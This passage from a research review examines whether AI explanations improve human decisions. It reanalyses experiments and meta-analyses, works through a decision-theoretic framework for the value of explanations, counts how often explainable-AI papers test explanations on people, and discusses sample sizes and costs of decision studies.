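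That preference is reasonable for people with a long queue of recordings, and it shows that they may not adopt the more accurate arrangement. The 30% figure needs more caution because each arrangement used a different patient's recording, and the AI happened to perform better on the one for the explained check than on the one for the unexplained check. The explained version also displayed the AI's confidence at each moment, so the benefit may not have come from the feature attributions.

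In an earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis, explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A reanalysis in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also found no improvement over unexplained advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a revised system on 76 dermatologists. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% with unexplained advice to 82.7% with explanations. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

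The gain is statistically significant, but the dermatologists all saw the 16 images with unexplained advice first and then again with explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this study found a gain and the earlier one did not. The new system was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image, which may have let them focus more on the diagnosis. If so, collecting ratings during a decision task could hide part of the benefit the task is meant to measure, and researchers who want both would do better to ask for the ratings at the end.

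## How much an explanation can improve a decision

Fraud analysts decided no better with explanations, while the radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues may have gained several points from step-by-step reasoning. Across many experiments, the average benefit of an explanation is close to zero. But explanations could improve decisions a lot on some of those tasks and hardly at all on others, so the average is a poor guide to any single task.

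### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions or outcomes, so they gave 370 effect sizes, which Guo and colleagues mistakenly call studies. People saw explanations in 142 of the 370 comparisons.

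The effect sizes are differences between average scores, divided by the standard deviation of individual people's scores. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.6 means a gain of 6 percentage points.

| Comparison | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

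The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. AI advice helped people by about the same amount whether or not it came with an explanation. In both groups, people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Explanations could still have a small benefit. If the two groups of results were independent, the difference of −0.03 in the first row would have a margin of error of about 0.17 either way. A true benefit of 0.14 would be consistent with this result, and would equal 1.4 points if people's scores vary as above. The experiments being compared also differed in much more than their explanations. Researchers who added explanations may have picked harder tasks or weaker models, and only an experiment that randomly assigns explanations can rule this out.

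A better predictor of the results was whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used an AI with 73% accuracy on several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than the 73% they would have scored by always copying it. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

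Explanations look more promising in the same team's update on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. AI assistance improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Language models may give more useful reasons than older systems did. But this is again a comparison across experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory and didn't correct for the number of factors they tested. The gains are measured against people working alone, so they include the benefit of the advice itself.

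### Persuasive explanations from a language model

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, isolated the effect of explanations by giving all 320 participants predictions from GPT-4o but explanations to only some of them. Participants judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. They all saw the details of each case and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest also saw GPT-4o's reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping, and participants learned after each of their 20 decisions whether they had been right.

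Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make decisions worse, but they found no clear sign of this. People did follow the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, and the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Extremely persuasive explanations had less effect on reliance but slowed people down, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen.

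Following a mostly correct AI more often should raise accuracy slightly. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept another 5% of all its recommendations, accuracy should rise by two points. The experiment had 80 people per group making 20 decisions each, so it could easily have missed a gain that small. It is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

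*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the accuracy of people who had already seen an AI's prediction, before and after they saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy stayed at 34% when the AI was wrong and fell from 65% to 62% when the AI was right. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit in either case.

### The best possible score

A null result might mean that the explanation was bad, or that no explanation could have helped much with that task. To tell these apart, Guo and colleagues first write the task as a decision problem. A loan officer, for example, can either approve or decline an application. The officer doesn't yet know the state, which is whether the applicant would repay or default. Each action has a payoff in each state, and the prior odds describe how common each state is.

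They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each state occurs with each set of features and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of action *a* in state *s*. A reasoner who knows only the prior odds must treat every case alike, while one who sees the features *x* can choose separately for each case:

**R₀ = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]**

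**Rₓ = E[maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]]**

From these scores, Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation:

- The theoretic value is Rₓ − R₀, the most that anyone could gain by telling cases apart. It is the same for every explanation of a given task.
- The human-complementary value is Rₓ − R_H. Here R_H is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the decisions that people made without the explanation, so the difference is the information those decisions missed.
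- The behavioural value is people's average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it, measured in an experiment.

R_H can be higher than people's own score. For example, if an officer got nearly every case wrong, an ideal reasoner could score very well by reversing the officer's decisions.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Most explanations are calculations from the features and the model's prediction. Someone who already has both could in principle do the calculation themselves, so the result can't help them distinguish two cases that looked the same before. If *ŷ* is the prediction and *z* the explanation, then:

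**P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)**

The probabilities don't change, so the best action and the expected payoff don't either. If the person can see all the features the model used, the prediction also adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, because it too is calculated from those features.

Explanations can still help people, who overlook features, misjudge their importance and run out of time. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes how someone might compare the model's use of the features with their own idea of how those features relate to the outcome. A mismatch could lead them to notice a detail they had missed. The comparison requires some knowledge of the subject. Guo and colleagues point out that a person with no idea how the features or the predictions relate to the truth would have no grounds for judging an explanation, unless it directly gave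 something like the probability that the AI was right.

The result also depends on the person having all the information the model uses. If the model uses a blood test result that the doctor doesn't have, an explanation that mentions it could help even an ideal doctor.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, and the officer can see each applicant's income and debt.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay | Would default |
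|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Steady income, high debt | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Unsteady income, low debt | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Unsteady income, high debt | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Suppose a loan officer approves all applicants with a steady income and ignores a model that recommends approving all applicants with low debt. Once the model's explanations start to give debt as the main reason, the officer bases half of the decisions on debt.

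The table below measures this both by the number of correct decisions and by profit, where a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 3 and a declined application earns nothing.

| Who decides | Correct decisions | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner with only the prior odds (R₀) | 60 | 0 |
| Officer without explanations | 68 | −4 |
| Ideal reasoner who sees only those decisions (R_H) | 68 | 0 |
| Officer with explanations | 72 | 4 |
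| Ideal reasoner who sees income and debt (Rₓ) | 76 | 24 |

For correct decisions, the theoretic value is 16, the human-complementary value is 8 and the behavioural value is 4. With the explanations, the officer gained half of what they had been missing. An ideal reasoner who already sees income and debt would score 76 with or without the explanations.

For profit, the three values are 24, 24 and 8. The officer still falls far short because the best policy is now to approve only the 40 safest applicants. Half of the improvement came from eliminating a loss, which the officer could have done by declining everyone. Guo and colleagues regard scores below R₀ as a sign of a poorly designed task, since telling people the prior odds might have helped.

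A behavioural value near zero can therefore mean three things. If the theoretic value is small, the details of each case hardly matter to the decision. If the human-complementary value is small, people were already using those details well. If both are large, the details could have improved people's decisions, but the explanation didn't help people use them.

In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, each outcome was correct for half of the test cases, so guessing from the prior odds alone would have scored 50%. GPT-4o scored at least 67% using the same details that participants saw, so the theoretic value was probably at least 17 percentage points. The null result therefore isn't due to the details being irrelevant to the task. However, people who had seen the prediction may have had little left to gain.

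### Two older experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. In both experiments, the payoff was accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | +0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
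| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 |

For the first three rows, the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The last two rows give the range of estimates across the four kinds of highlighting.

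The hotel task left a lot of room for improvement, because people's decisions without explanations contained only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Berger and colleagues report that people working alone on these reviews were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

But it's doubtful that people learned much from the explanations, because random heatmaps also raised accuracy by seven points, and they can't show anyone which words matter. The real heatmap's extra three points could be chance. Most of the gain probably came from people following the AI more often because any highlighting made it look more credible.

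On the book and beer reviews, an ideal reasoner who already had people's decisions would have gained almost nothing from also seeing most of the explanations. People without explanations already saw the AI's confidence and could read the reviews themselves. One kind of highlighting lowered accuracy on beer reviews by two points (95% confidence interval 1 to 3).

Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study. That is plausible, but they already knew the results. The prediction is also based on how much information the explanation contains, but in their theory explanations can help by getting people to use information in the case. Random heatmaps contain no useful information and still changed people's decisions. A low score on this check is a good reason to expect people to learn little, but it doesn't rule out a change in accuracy.

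They also built a task whose explanations contained plenty of information. An auditor had to judge whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments, using descriptions of the features most active inside the model. Three features let an ideal reasoner get close to the best possible score, but the auditor's accuracy rose by only two points with three and four points with five. The auditor was another language model, so people might have used the descriptions better or worse.

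### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer. Suppose a person asks whether a maze has a way out. If the AI only says yes, the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, they can check in seconds that the line never crosses a wall. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted source lets them check the answer to a factual question, such as where Einstein was born.

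Highlighted words in a film review aren't enough to verify an AI's answer. The AI might call a negative review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects. The reader still has to read the rest to find out that the reviewer hated the film. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend next year, no explanation can show today whether the AI's answer is right.

Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and whose answers people can always check. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept the AI's correct answers and work out the rest themselves, scoring 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

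Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published. Outperforming both is also a demanding standard. The gains on hotel reviews could be real without meeting it, and Fok and Weld expect such gains when explanations persuade people to trust an AI that is better than they are.

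Guo and colleagues object that an explanation doesn't have to reveal the answer to be useful. Even a general statement of the AI's accuracy could help if it led people to rely more on their own knowledge. In the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the warning about unusual apartments likewise helped without giving anyone the right price.

A loan experiment also suggests that an explanation can help people who can't check the AI's answer. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people judge eight applications each. Counterfactual explanations raised accuracy and made people follow the AI more when it was right, although people found them harder to understand. Feature attributions didn't raise accuracy. Participants couldn't check the AI's answers because no explanation can prove that an applicant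 will repay.

The two views are closer than they sound. An ideal reasoner would solve the maze instantly and gain nothing from the drawn route, so even Fok and Weld's best example helps only people with limited time and attention. Helping people check the AI's answer is probably the most dependable way for an explanation to be useful, and their table supports this. The claim that it is the only way is harder to defend, at least if the goal is to improve decisions rather than to outperform both the person and the AI working alone.

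### Missing payoffs and data

Few studies report everything needed to calculate these values. Payoffs are often unknown, as some were in the fraud studies. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of payoffs and taking the worst case. In the loan example, the payoffs determine how likely an applicant must be to repay before the bank approves them. That threshold is 50% when every mistake counts equally and 75% when a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns. At any threshold below 20%, the bank would approve everyone and the theoretic value would be zero. The worst case is therefore informative only if someone first rules out unrealistic payoffs.

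The calculation also needs cases that resemble the real ones and have known outcomes. If half of a study's cases are fraudulent, its prior odds, and so its R₀, differ from those of a company where fraud is rare. Very detailed cases can also make the best possible score look too high. Every hotel review is unique, for example, so a reasoner who had memorised the data would get every one right, and the best possible score would look like 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check that the score stays about the same on data they set aside. The result then depends on the grouping, and a crude grouping could hide differences that a person would notice.

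People may also know things that aren't in the data. A doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe even if the model has only an X-ray. To test for this, Guo and colleagues compare an ideal reasoner who has the model's features with one who also has people's decisions. If the decisions improve the score, people are using information that isn't in the features, and the best possible score is higher than it would be with the features alone.

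Their medical example shows how hard these data are to get. The decision is whether to do an invasive test for heart disease, and the theoretic value is 0.12, about a quarter of R₀. However, the researchers chose the payoff for demonstration. They also had no record of doctors making this decision, so they inferred it from X-ray reports with a fixed rule. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the doctors' decisions contained almost no useful information. This result could reflect how the doctors actually decide, or a flaw in the rule. A pilot in which real doctors decided without explanations would help show which, and Guo and colleagues recommend running one before choosing which explanation to test.

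## What published studies measure

Most of the experiments described so far tested explanations on people, and many scored people's decisions. How typical they are depends on how many papers on explainable AI test anything on people and what those human studies measure. A paper counts as having a human study even if it only asks two experts whether a heatmap looks sensible.

### How many papers test explanations on people

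The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. In 253 of these, the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "end-user evaluation" or "human feedback". The researchers reviewed the 253, excluded 16 that were off topic and found that 128 included a test of the method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

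This figure is best read as a minimum. To reach the review stage, a paper needed a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms didn't include "study" or "participants", so an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 200 participants" wouldn't have matched. Nobody checked the other 18,001 papers. If one in ten of them contained a human study, the true share would be about 11%.

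Other surveys suggest that Suh and colleagues' search missed many papers. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as they found. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* covers 97 such papers from only nine conferences over five years, and its search terms did include "user study" and "participant". Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 in healthcare alone.

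Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search could be off by a factor of ten, but note that even then only 7% of papers would have a human study. Nora Smith, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that asking whether a paper uses human evaluators "gets messy real fast".

The researchers also found no human test in 109 of the 237 on-topic papers. They conclude that nearly half of the papers that directly claim human explainability never test the claim. But a phrase like "human feedback" can also describe how a model was trained, and some of the 109 papers used data from people only for training, so they may never have claimed to include a human test.

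Suh and colleagues also cite a much higher figure from a 2023 survey, in which Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked sensible.

The two figures differ largely because the researchers sampled papers differently. Nauta and colleagues classified the evaluation in every paper in their sample, so a user study counted even if the abstract didn't use the right phrase. Leading conferences may also expect more evaluation than the wide range of journals and preprints in Scopus. The Scopus sample includes some papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, which may not need a user study, although Suh and colleagues think these are few.

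The newest count comes from *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which examined 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. About 11% claimed to include a user study, a share between those in the two earlier counts, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Many of these papers study a model's inner workings and may not be aimed at a particular user, which could partly explain why the share with user studies is lower than in the 2023 survey.

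A language model produced the counts by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers at random and agreed with 22. Only one or two of those answers would have been about user studies, too few to show how accurate the 11% is. They also report rates of 19% at a computer vision conference and 20% at a language processing conference in 2025. Those rates match 5 of 26 papers and 11 of 56, so they are very imprecise.

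Somewhere between a tenth and a fifth of papers on explanations at leading AI conferences test those explanations on people. The share across the whole field is less clear but almost certainly well above 0.7%.

User studies seem uncommon in practical projects too. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 people with experience of explanation methods, most of them academics, how they had checked that the explanations in a recent project were correct. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and four had run a user study.

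### What the human studies measure

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* groups its 97 papers by what they measured, and a paper can appear in several groups. Thirty-one measured trust, and 22 asked people to rate their own understanding. Twenty-five tested understanding, for example by forward simulation or by asking people to predict which features mattered. Twenty measured how well people made final decisions with the AI's help, usually by accuracy or time.

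These groups overlap little. Only 6 of the 31 papers on trust also measured people's performance with the AI. Only 5 of the 97 papers both measured performance and tested understanding, so few of them could show whether one predicts the other. The trust group includes some behavioural measures, such as how often people agreed with the AI, so it isn't a count of self-reports alone.

The healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found similar results. Of its 82 studies, 23 scored people's performance against the truth. The studies most often measured understanding (33 studies), followed by trust (30 or 31, as the review gives both numbers) and confidence (22). Of the 33 studies of understanding, 17 relied only on people's own ratings, and just two used a questionnaire to test people's mental model of the system.

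Some of these studies had good reasons not to score decisions. Ten were purely qualitative, and a study might aim to find out what clinicians want from an explanation before anyone builds the final system. But 50 of the 82 studies were about using explanations to support decisions, and only 17 of those measured performance, so about two-thirds didn't measure whether people made better decisions.

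Self-reports are even more dominant in the studies covered by *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on systems such as search engines and recommenders. Of the 126 measurements of explainability it records, 113 fall into categories that researchers mainly measured with questionnaires, such as usefulness and satisfaction. The other 13 are records of behaviour, such as clicks on an explanation or time spent looking at it.

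Even simulatability, a person's ability to reproduce the model's reasoning, appears in this survey as a rating. In one example, people report whether they believe they could give an explanation similar to the system's. A forward simulation test would check whether they could.

Zhang and colleagues recorded only measures of the explanation itself, so a study could have scored people's decisions without this appearing in the count. The 126 measurements therefore don't show that 90% of these studies ignored performance. Some of these systems, such as film recommenders, may also have no correct decision to score.

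Scored decisions are much more common in the review by Raees and Papangelis, but only because of how they chose the studies. They started with 729 search results and kept 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Sixteen of the 22 measured decision accuracy and 13 measured overreliance. These counts don't show how common the measures are elsewhere.

In the review, 20 of the 22 studies that measured behaviour also collected ratings. A high rate of self-reports in a survey therefore doesn't mean that the studies relied on self-reports alone.

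The table compares the surveys. Percentages within a row can add up to more than 100% because a study can use several measures.

| Survey | Field and years | Selection rule | Denominator | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Explainable AI, past decade | Explainability terms in title or abstract | 18,254 papers | Human study found: 0.7% |
| Nauta and colleagues | Leading AI conferences, survey published in 2023 | Papers on explainable AI | 300 papers | Evaluation with users: about 20%; anecdotal evidence only: about 33% |
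| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Three machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | Explainability terms in abstract, then a language model's judgement | 617 papers | User study: 11%; faithfulness test: 56% |
| Pičulin and colleagues | Explainable AI, survey published in 2025 | Papers with user studies | 607 papers | Most lack a baseline or placebo explanations; most differ from real use |
| *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* | Nine AI and human-computer interaction conferences, five years to about 2022 | Papers with human studies of explanations | 97 papers | Trust: 32%; self-rated understanding: 23%; tested understanding: 26%; performance with AI: 21% |
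| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | Healthcare, up to May 2024 | User studies with a real AI model and suitable participants | 82 studies | Trust: 37% or 38%; understanding: 40%, about half of it from ratings alone; decision performance: 28%; participants with medical training: 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Interactive information systems, up to January 2024 | User studies of explainability | 126 measurements in 100 articles | Mainly self-report categories: 90%; records of behaviour: 10% |
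| Raees and Papangelis | Decisions with AI help, 2018–2025 | Studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance | 22 studies | Decision accuracy: 73%; self-reports: 91%; lay participants or crowd workers: 91% |

Roughly 2% to 6% of papers on explainable AI measure whether people perform better with the AI's help, if 11% to 20% of papers include a human study and 21% to 28% of human studies measure performance. The true share could fall outside this range because the two sets of figures come from different groups of papers. Many of the 97 papers come from conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers probably measure performance more often than at machine learning conferences.

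### Baselines and participants

Pičulin and colleagues report that most of their 607 papers lacked a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. A study counted in the table as measuring decision performance can therefore be unable to separate the benefit of the explanation from that of the AI's advice.

Pičulin and colleagues also found that most studies poorly reflected real users and real applications. The review of reliance measures supports this finding, since 20 of its 22 studies used lay participants or crowd workers. About half of the 22 listed this as a limitation, and seven used a simulated AI. Zhang and colleagues counted 35 studies with domain experts among the 121 they surveyed, but more than half of the 121 didn't report participants' knowledge of the subject.

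The share looks far better in healthcare, where 75 of the 82 studies (91%) included people with medical training, but this is partly because Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had already excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people with no medical background who judged breast cancer predictions. Adding these papers back would lower the share to 75%. People with medical training also aren't always the intended users. A medical student, for example, may never make the decision that a tool for specialists supports.

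Studies with the right participants are often small. Of the 41 purely quantitative healthcare studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. That may be enough to discover that a display is confusing, but it is usually too few to detect an accuracy gain of a few percentage points.

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reports that 170 of 206 peer-reviewed papers with user studies did not justify their sample size. Of 117 quantitative papers, 94 stated at least some conclusions without limiting them to the people in the study, for instance by writing that people "prefer" an explanation rather than that participants "preferred" it. Verb tense is an overly strict test of overgeneralisation, but a preference among crowd workers may not hold for radiologists.

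### Is heavy reliance on ratings a measured fact?

Papers on explainable AI often state that the field depends too much on subjective measures, but few count how often studies use them. The healthcare review gives the best count for decision support because it records both ratings and scored performance for the same studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* also allows a comparison, though its trust group mixes ratings with behaviour. Zhang and colleagues count how often researchers use ratings to assess explanations, but not how often researchers use ratings instead of measuring decisions.

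Other researchers make the claim without giving figures to support it. Raees and Papangelis begin by stating that research has "primarily used trust measurements", but their 22 studies can't confirm this because each had to include an objective measure. Jessica Hullman describes the state of the art as something like testing explanations against every criterion that ignores the task, but she doesn't count the studies that do this. Suh and colleagues write that "many" of their 128 human evaluations asked little more than whether people found something explainable, but they don't say how many.

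The counts support the claim that most human studies don't score decisions, but they don't show that most use only ratings. Many test understanding, record behaviour or interview people, and others combine several of these. The broader assertions may well be right, and they come from people who have read a lot of this research.

Forward simulation is harder to count than ratings. The 26% in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* covers all objective tests of understanding, so the share that used forward simulation could be much smaller. In healthcare, such tests seem to be rare. There is therefore stronger evidence that researchers often use self-reports than that they often use forward simulation.

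### Has practice changed since 2020?

The number of human studies has grown. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of saliency maps, found 68 user studies published from 2016 to 2024, most of them after 2020. In healthcare, 80 of the 82 studies date from 2019 or later. But research on explainable AI has also expanded, so the share of papers that include a human study may not have risen.

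That share has been flat recently. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, the share of papers claiming a user study went from 11.4% to 11.1% at NeurIPS between 2023 and 2024, and from 10.5% to 8.6% at ICML. At ICLR, it went from 10.9% in 2024 to 11.0% in 2025. These small changes could easily be due to chance, and the series starts too late to show what happened just after 2020. The 20% from Nauta and colleagues can't be used as an earlier point in this series because they used a different set of papers and counted differently.

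Measures of reliance have become more precise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten use relative AI reliance and nine use relative self-reliance, two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. For both, participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer.

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the right answer.
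- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose someone starts with the wrong answer on ten questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on six. Their relative AI reliance is 60%. If they start with the right answer on five questions that the AI gets wrong, and keep it on four, their relative self-reliance is 80%. Neither measure counts questions where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because following the AI there doesn't show that the person can tell good advice from bad.

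Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice could also change how they use it, as it may have done in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Studies that do this may therefore make a tool that shows its recommendation straight away look better than it is.

It is unclear whether human studies have become more likely to score decisions. The share that measured performance was 21% in the 97 papers up to about 2022 and 28% in the healthcare studies up to 2024. With samples of this size, the seven-point gap could be due to chance, and the two surveys cover different fields. Detecting a real change would require applying the same selection rule and definitions to papers from before and after 2020.

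## Why cheap measures persist

Researchers may avoid scoring decisions because it costs more, because it takes more data to get a clear answer, or because conferences accept papers without it. In some projects, a cheaper test is the right one. The evidence for these reasons varies. In the table, a reason is "documented" if someone has counted or measured it, "argued" if researchers assert it from experience, and "inferred" if it follows from theory or arithmetic but nobody has shown that it affects what researchers do.

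| Possible reason | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of people, especially professionals, take more time and money | Documented, but mostly outside explainable AI | Reported costs and a survey of AI safety and ethics researchers |
| Improvements in decisions can take more data to detect than differences in ratings | Inferred | Sample-size arithmetic |
| Leading conferences accept new methods that nobody has tested on people | Documented | Counts of published papers |
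| Publishing discourages decision studies, especially those with null results | Argued | First-hand accounts |
| A cheaper test sometimes suits the purpose | Argued | Researchers' accounts of their own projects |

### What a decision study costs

Measuring people's decisions can be cheap. Buçinca and colleagues paid each person $5 for the decision task, which took ten minutes on average, and $2 for the simulation task, in which people predicted the AI's output, which took seven. Before any fees, the total was $565 for the 113 people in the decision task and $400 for the 200 in the simulation task. If a team already pays crowd workers to predict a model's output, cost is a weak reason not to ask them for decisions instead.

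Studying professionals at work is harder. Judging by average review times, the three analysts in the second fraud study spent about 61 hours on 3,500 transactions, not counting training or interviews. At an assumed $50 an hour, their time would have cost about $3,000, so wages were probably not the main obstacle. The researchers needed a company willing to share its data and let its analysts take part. Chen and Talwalkar point out that participating took the analysts away from their daily work. The researchers also needed to know which transactions were fraudulent. Records of outcomes are often incomplete. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

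The best evidence that practical constraints affect researchers' choices comes from a neighbouring field, AI safety and ethics. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in that field how much various barriers had affected their research on people. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, funding 2.3 and access to participants 1.8. Effects on publication averaged 1.0, and effects on careers 0.93.

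The researchers also interviewed 17 people. After losing a grant, one could not run a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. The neuroscience study was probably unusually expensive, so the typical difference in cost may be much smaller.

Training also matters. Uncertainty about methods held back technical researchers more than sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting (1.9 versus 0.87). So did a preference for existing datasets (1.7 versus 0.71). For someone trained in machine learning, a benchmark may be easier than an experiment, even when the experiment is affordable.

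These results may not carry over to explainable AI. Many respondents came from one conference, and researchers who are sceptical of human studies were probably under-represented. The ratings are also self-reports, and people may not notice how much their field's habits shape their choices. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest cost and speed as reasons for the lack of user studies in machine learning research on explanations, but they describe this as anecdotal.

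### How many answers a study needs

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power and a 5% significance level. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a chosen size if it exists, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. To compare two accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs roughly this many independent decisions:

**n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

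The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. For the nutrition study's rise from 68% to 74%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.41 ÷ 0.0036, or about 890 decisions.

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 68% against 74% | About 890 independent decisions |
| Accuracy of 48% against 63% on the AI's mistakes | About 170 decisions on mistakes, or 670 decisions in all if the AI errs a quarter of the time |
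| Ratings half a standard deviation apart | About 64 people |

The more accurate an AI is, the more decisions a study must collect to examine its mistakes. If the AI erred 5% of the time, a study would need about 3,400 decisions to get 170 on cases the AI got wrong.

The table makes decision studies look harder than they are, because each person can make many decisions. If everyone judged 24 plates, 890 decisions would take only 37 people. But as in the nutrition study, repeated answers from one person count for less than answers from different people. The usual correction multiplies the number of decisions by:

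**1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ**

Here *m* is the number of answers per person, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. A person's 24 answers give as much information as answers from 24 different people if ρ is 0, but no more than a single answer if ρ is 1. With a ρ of 0.05, the study needs 2.15 times as many answers as it would with a ρ of 0, or about 80 people per group. With a ρ of 0.10, it needs about 123 per group, and at $5 per person the two groups would cost $1,230. Showing each person both versions can reduce these numbers, because differences in ability then largely cancel out.

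The advantage of ratings also depends on how far apart the groups' average ratings are. If they differed by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the study would need about 390 people per group.

Many studies are too small to measure both ratings and decision accuracy well. Suppose each group has 64 people who make ten decisions each, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.05 between decisions by the same person. The study has an 80% chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation difference in ratings, but only about a 50% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 68% to 74%. Even if an explanation improved both, the researchers could easily find a significant effect on ratings and none on decisions.

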